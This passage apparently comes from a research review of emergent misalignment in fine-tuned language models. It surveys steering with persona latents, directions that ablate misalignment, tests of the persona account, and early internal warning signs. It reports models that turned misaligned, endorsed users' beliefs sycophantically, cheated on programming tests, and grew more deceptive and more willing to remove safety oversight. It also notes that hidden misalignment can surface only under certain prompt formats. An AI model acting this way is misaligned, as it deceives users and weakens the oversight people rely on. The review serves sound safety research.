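*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Steering with one latent made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Latents chosen for their meaning produced average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6%, compared with 0.06% to 0.20% for control latents drawn at random from those whose activation had increased most. But only a fifth of the chosen latents caused misalignment, and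 a latent's rank by activation increase didn't predict how well steering with it worked.

The latents that change most therefore needn't be the ones that matter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular answer:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on that answer. A latent scores high if it is unusually active and increasing its activation would make the answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtracted the scores for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers to the same prompts. The top 100 latents by this difference included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by activation change.

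The highest-scoring latent responds to heated political writing, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53%. In a separate case study, the same latent scored highest for endorsing a user's beliefs when the model shouldn't, and steering with it increased this behavior by 40%. Because the latent produces both faults, it is hard to describe as one villainous character.

Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies a latent that is most active at the start of the assistant's replies and becomes much less active after training on bad advice. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models tested. Many of the latents that restored good behaviour did little harm when researchers suppressed them in the original model, so losing the usual assistant character probably isn't enough to make a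 model misaligned.

### Does one direction work for every model?

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues found a direction without an autoencoder by averaging a fine-tuned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracting the average over its aligned ones. Wang and colleagues report that adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and that removing it, as in amnesic probing, made many different misaligned models more aligned.

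If a direction from one variant works on others, different kinds of bad data may change the model in the same way. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that cosine similarities between the directions Soligo and colleagues extracted were mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Li, Dai and colleagues then compared directions from a wider range of training data.

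| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical and bad financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

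The last row compares two versions of the same advice, so the format of the data must account for much of the difference. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, also reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Removing the direction found in that model cut this to 1.30%, but removing the one found in the insecure-code variant raised it to 15.28%. This is strong evidence against a single direction that works for every model, but it doesn't explain why misalignment rose. The insecure-code direction may overlap with something protective, such as the assistant feature, or the model may be sensitive to losing any one of many directions. Removing random directions would help distinguish these explanations. The remaining 1.30% isn't surprising, because the experiments with refitted probes showed that removing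 a single direction can leave the same information elsewhere.

### Testing the persona account

Nadaf fine-tuned variants with part of the representation removed throughout training. To choose that part, Nadaf gave the original Qwen2.5-14B identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. This gave four main directions in each of four subject areas, and they overlapped far more than random directions would.

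| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the original model, without fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

Nadaf extracted the directions before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have created them. Removing them from an already fine-tuned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, which suggests they matter more while the behaviour is forming than afterwards.

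These results support the persona account, but only in one model. Removing the directions also stopped the model from giving the bad advice in its training data, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may therefore have prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour as well as from generalising it, although the two scores aren't independent because both come from the same judge's ratings. The random control is imperfect because it removed the same number of directions, but those directions may have carried much less of the model's activity.

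Li and colleagues argue against the persona account with a measurement made before fine-tuning. For 822 varied prompts, they measured how far the original model's representation of each prompt was from its average representation of the training data. Prompts closer to the training data produced worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the best layer, so predictions for individual prompts would be less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

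When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to act evil, distance had almost no correlation with misbehaviour on average. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil persona. That seems right, but Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't require a complete switch. Fine-tuning could strengthen a persona feature more on prompts that resemble the training data, whereas an instruction to be evil applies to every prompt.

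*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein's results are consistent with this, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. It is harder for erosion to explain why Wang and colleagues' model without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o. The weakened assistant latent suggests that erosion and persona features could both contribute.

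Another possibility is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve its original answers when playing various characters. If the assistant still became harmful, a change in its character would be enough to cause misalignment without a general collapse.

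Most of this work also uses a single misalignment rate, which may combine more than one phenomenon. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm latent could increase factual errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment in their insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had rebuilt much of the model. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that rapid recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in the length of the training responses. After Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned GPT-4o variants on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the models still showed misalignment at a rate of 0.41% when prompted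 to answer as Python strings.

### Warnings before the outputs changed

Wang and colleagues also trained variants on mixtures of good and bad data. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic-persona latent was already more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. This comparison across variants doesn't show whether the latent would become more active before misaligned answers appeared in a single training run.

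Different prompts might have revealed the problem at that dose too. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%, and some misalignment remained in models trained on only 5% insecure code. An internal measurement may therefore be most useful when researchers don't know which prompts would trigger the behaviour.

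In a second such case, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. The model scored 0% on their misalignment test, but its toxic-persona latent was more active than in a variant trained without cheating. In other tests, the cheating model was also more deceptive and more willing to remove safety oversight.

However, the researchers knew to watch this latent because they had already studied misaligned models. As a partial check, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million. Someone who didn't know what to look for would still have had to pick them out of those 100.

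Other internal warnings are less specific. Nadaf measured how the first training step would shift the model's preference for misaligned answers on each prompt, and this correlated with the shifts during later training at 0.77 to 0.80. But the measurement mostly predicted which prompts were easy to shift, and the shifts also occurred with the educational data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Fierro and Roger that detected misalignment during training by comparing parameter changes with a known misalignment direction, though only in 7-billion-parameter models. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the effect.

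### Where do the persona features come from?

Steering shows that a direction can control a behaviour, but not which training text produced the direction. Nadaf's directions existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but the model had gone through pretraining and instruction tuning by then, so either could have created them.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the persona features to human writing by searching a million web documents for those that most activated the features. Many were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on the same content shifted the models' behaviour when a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers. The form of the text, or some feature of machine-written language, evidently matters as well as its subject.

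This doesn't rule out a role for the stories in pretraining. A model may need many of them to learn what a villain is like, even if training on more of them later doesn't make it act like one. The documents also came from a substitute corpus, because the models' developers haven't published the real one.

The direct test would use the same method as for grammar. Researchers would pretrain one model on text without villainous characters and a matched control on text that includes them, then fine-tune both on the same bad advice. If only the first model stayed aligned on other topics, the villainous characters would have been necessary for the effect under that training recipe. The test would require two pretraining runs and a filter that could remove villains from novels, news reports and forum posts without also removing most discussion of right and wrong.
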